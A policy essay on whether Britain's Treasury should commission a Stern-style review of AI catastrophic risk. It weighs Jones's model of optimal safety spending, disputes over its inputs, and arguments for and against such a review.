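Finance ministries have already received economists' advice on AI. In December 2024 a panel chaired by Luis Videgaray, a former Mexican finance minister, presented *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking* (Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) to the G7's finance officials. The panel included Korinek and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation published *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a literature review on AI's expected economic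 effects and how governments might regulate it.

An Australian minister has come closest to the subject itself. Andrew Leigh, an economist who holds a junior post in the Treasury portfolio, gave a university lecture in May 2026 that the Australian Treasury put online as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He argued that economists have largely neglected extinction, and he treated it as a market failure like the ones Stern described. A company that builds a more powerful model keeps much of the profit but would bear only a fraction of the loss if the model caused a disaster. A country that pays for safeguards protects every other country too, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Successful prevention is also invisible, so it is a poor way to win votes. But one minister's lecture did not commit the Australian government to anything, and Leigh said he was not advocating any single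 policy.

Stern has not asked for an AI review. In his anniversary article for *Prospect*, he wrote about AI as a help to climate policy, for example in discovering battery materials.

### What a review could calculate

Leigh took his main numbers from Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He argues that people will accept large costs to avoid a small chance of death, and that economists already have a way to put a price on avoiding it, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

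American officials value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in effect values their life at $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than America's yearly GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, which Jones puts at roughly 5% of GDP, if the spending works.

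To allow for the chance that it doesn't, he built a small model. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what is left of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which shrinks the removable part from 0.5% to about 0.17% and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. Beyond that point, people would gain more from consuming the next dollar than from spending it on safety.

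| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

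Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The two-thirds share depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability that such spending is justified.

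The objection that hurt Stern most among economists, which was to his discount rate, would hardly matter for these figures. Most of the damage in Stern's calculations fell on people who would live centuries later, so his case depended on that rate. Jones counts only people who are alive now, over ten years, and discounts at about 1% a year. Raising the rate to the 6% that Weitzman thought most economists would accept, with the rest of the baseline unchanged, still gives about 10% of GDP.

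### The inputs in dispute

The probability of catastrophe matters most, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. But they were asked about long-run outcomes, and about humanity permanently losing control as well as dying out, so the figures don't directly fit a model of one decade. If a review used 5% anyway, the best spending in Jones's baseline would be about a third of GDP. If it used anything below about 0.24%, the best spending would be nothing. Some informed people put the probability below 0.24% and others put it above 5%, so the review's answer would depend largely on which probability it used.

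How much spending can reduce the risk is nearly as uncertain. Jones assumed, without deriving either figure from data, that half the risk is removable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that. If spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend would again be zero. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones says he can't give the exact right number.

A British review would also have to use the British value of preventing a death, which the Treasury's guidance puts at roughly £2 million, far below the American figure. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth £20,000 a person, about half of Britain's annual GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is between 2% and 3% of GDP a year, which is still more than Stern's 1%.

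Jones assumed that companies will build advanced AI and asked only how much to spend on making it safer. In 2024 he had asked how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. He found that if AI also cures diseases, fairly large risks can be worth taking, because people also die while cures are delayed. A Treasury reviewer would have to report both results together, and opponents of regulation would quote the second.

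### The case for a review

The Treasury wants AI to spread quickly. At the institute's launch, the Chancellor said she wanted Britain to be "the fastest adopter of AI in the G7" and listed regulatory uncertainty among the barriers (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). If the same ministry then reported that AI needed costly safeguards, few people could put it down to habit or self-interest. The advice would go against the ministry's interest more clearly than Stern's did, because Stern's government already had a climate target to defend by 2005, while no British government has promised to spend even 1% of GDP on making AI safe.

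A review could also address the usual objection that safeguards reduce growth too much. At present one side talks about lost output and the other about extinction, and a minister has no way to compare the two. Reeves said AI could add up to £140 billion to output by 2035. If the gain builds up steadily to £140 billion a year, a rule that delayed AI's benefits in Britain by three months would lose about £35 billion in total, or some £500 a person. At £2 million a life, it is worth paying £500 to avoid a 1-in-4,000 chance of death. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone in Britain dying by more than 1 in 4,000.

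Nobody can say whether a given rule would reduce the risk from AI by one chance in 4,000. But a minister might find it easier to argue about whether a rule is worth that reduction than about whether AI is an existential threat. Officials could use the same method to compare rules, even if they never agreed on the overall risk.

Some people who worry about AI already see economics as a source of respectability. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post about Jones's paper on a forum for effective altruists, calls mainstream economics a powerful means of "legitimation". (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Leigh has used Jones's paper in a lecture, but so far no government appears to have changed its budget because of it. An admirer of Stern would say that is because Jones's estimate lacks a ministry's backing. The AIEI has that backing but has not produced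 an estimate of its own.

### The case against

Stern's estimate of 1% of GDP was for things that engineers knew how to build, such as wind farms and better-insulated houses. AI has no comparable list of remedies with known costs. The same forum post puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. One per cent of British GDP is around £30 billion a year, hundreds of times as much, and it is hard to see what most of it would buy. Many of the proposed safeguards are rules about testing or delay, whose main cost is forgone output rather than government spending. A review could therefore frighten ministers without giving them anything affordable to do. O'Neill's review did offer an affordable remedy, and governments still did not fund most of it.

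The Treasury's enthusiasm for growth would make a warning about AI more credible, but it also makes the Treasury less likely to commission a review, or to appoint somebody who might deliver such a warning. The economic analysis that ministries usually ask for also tends to favour fewer rules. In the IMF paper *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues calculated that halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI could together raise the gains in output by two-thirds. A reviewer who relied on models like that, with no term for catastrophe, would produce an argument for deregulation under the Treasury's name.

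Most of the companies building the most advanced models are American or Chinese. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has an American owner. The three-month delay in the example would cost British firms and workers money but barely change the risk unless the United States and China did the same. Stern faced a similar problem, but Parliament could at least order British power stations to emit less.

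Diski and Collington (2024) are more hopeful in *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK*, a study of what AI regulators could learn from climate policy. They accept that the course of both problems is set globally, but think Britain can still lead. The Treasury has also commissioned a review of mostly foreign technology companies before. Jason Furman, who had chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, led a review of digital competition for Hammond's Treasury and reported in March 2019. He proposed a new unit to regulate the biggest platforms, and Parliament gave it legal powers in 2024. American companies must obey its rules if they want British customers. However, those rules govern what the companies sell in Britain, and a dangerous model could do harm here without being sold here.

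Economists also disagree about what AI will do to the economy even if nothing goes wrong. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, summarised in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. Fair Observer's *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* (2026) reports that researchers affiliated with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found economists expected American growth of about 2.5% a year, or 3.5% to 4% if firms adopt AI rapidly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted 10% to 15%. An Oxford academic, writing in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), called such hopes "an illusion, if not a delusion". He argued that manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the British and American economies, so doubling their productivity would give total output a one-time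 gain of only 20%.

The objection that economists would dispute an AI review is probably the weakest. Like Stern's review, it could survive such a dispute if ministers wanted it only as a general endorsement. It could not if they used it to set a tax or justify a delay, because companies would pay other economists to attack its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the reviewer would have little data to defend that estimate.

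There may also be less need for an economist than there was in 2005. Burnham acted on a warning from AISI without waiting for a cost estimate. If his government drafts a law that would cost companies money or slow the spread of AI, ministers will have to argue with the Treasury about whether the law is worth it. An economic review would be more useful in that argument than as a way to get the prime minister's attention.

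### Fifteen months

The Stern Review took 15 months from commission to publication. The concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere rose by less than 1% in that time, so the problem Stern described in October 2006 was essentially the one Brown had asked about.

AI moves much faster. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that rate, it would double about four times during a 15-month review, from 27 hours, which is about the best that public models can do now, to more than 400 hours, or over ten working weeks. Longer tasks don't translate directly into a higher chance of catastrophe, and the trend may not last. But both of Jones's most uncertain inputs, the size of the risk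 and what can be done about it, could change considerably by the end of the review.

AI could also speed up the review. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman, the former head of the Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did when he ran it. Many of his friends and former colleagues objected. Even if he is right, his estimate is about analysis, and Stern spent much of his 15 months consulting people and explaining his approach to them. A reviewer who skipped that work would finish sooner but could less credibly claim to speak for others.

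It would make more sense to publish a first estimate within a few months and revise it regularly, as Bengio's panel does with the evidence on AI safety. A method that officials could rerun whenever the inputs changed would be more useful to them than a single famous number. They already treat the carbon price in project appraisal as open to revision, and have replaced the one based on Stern's estimate.
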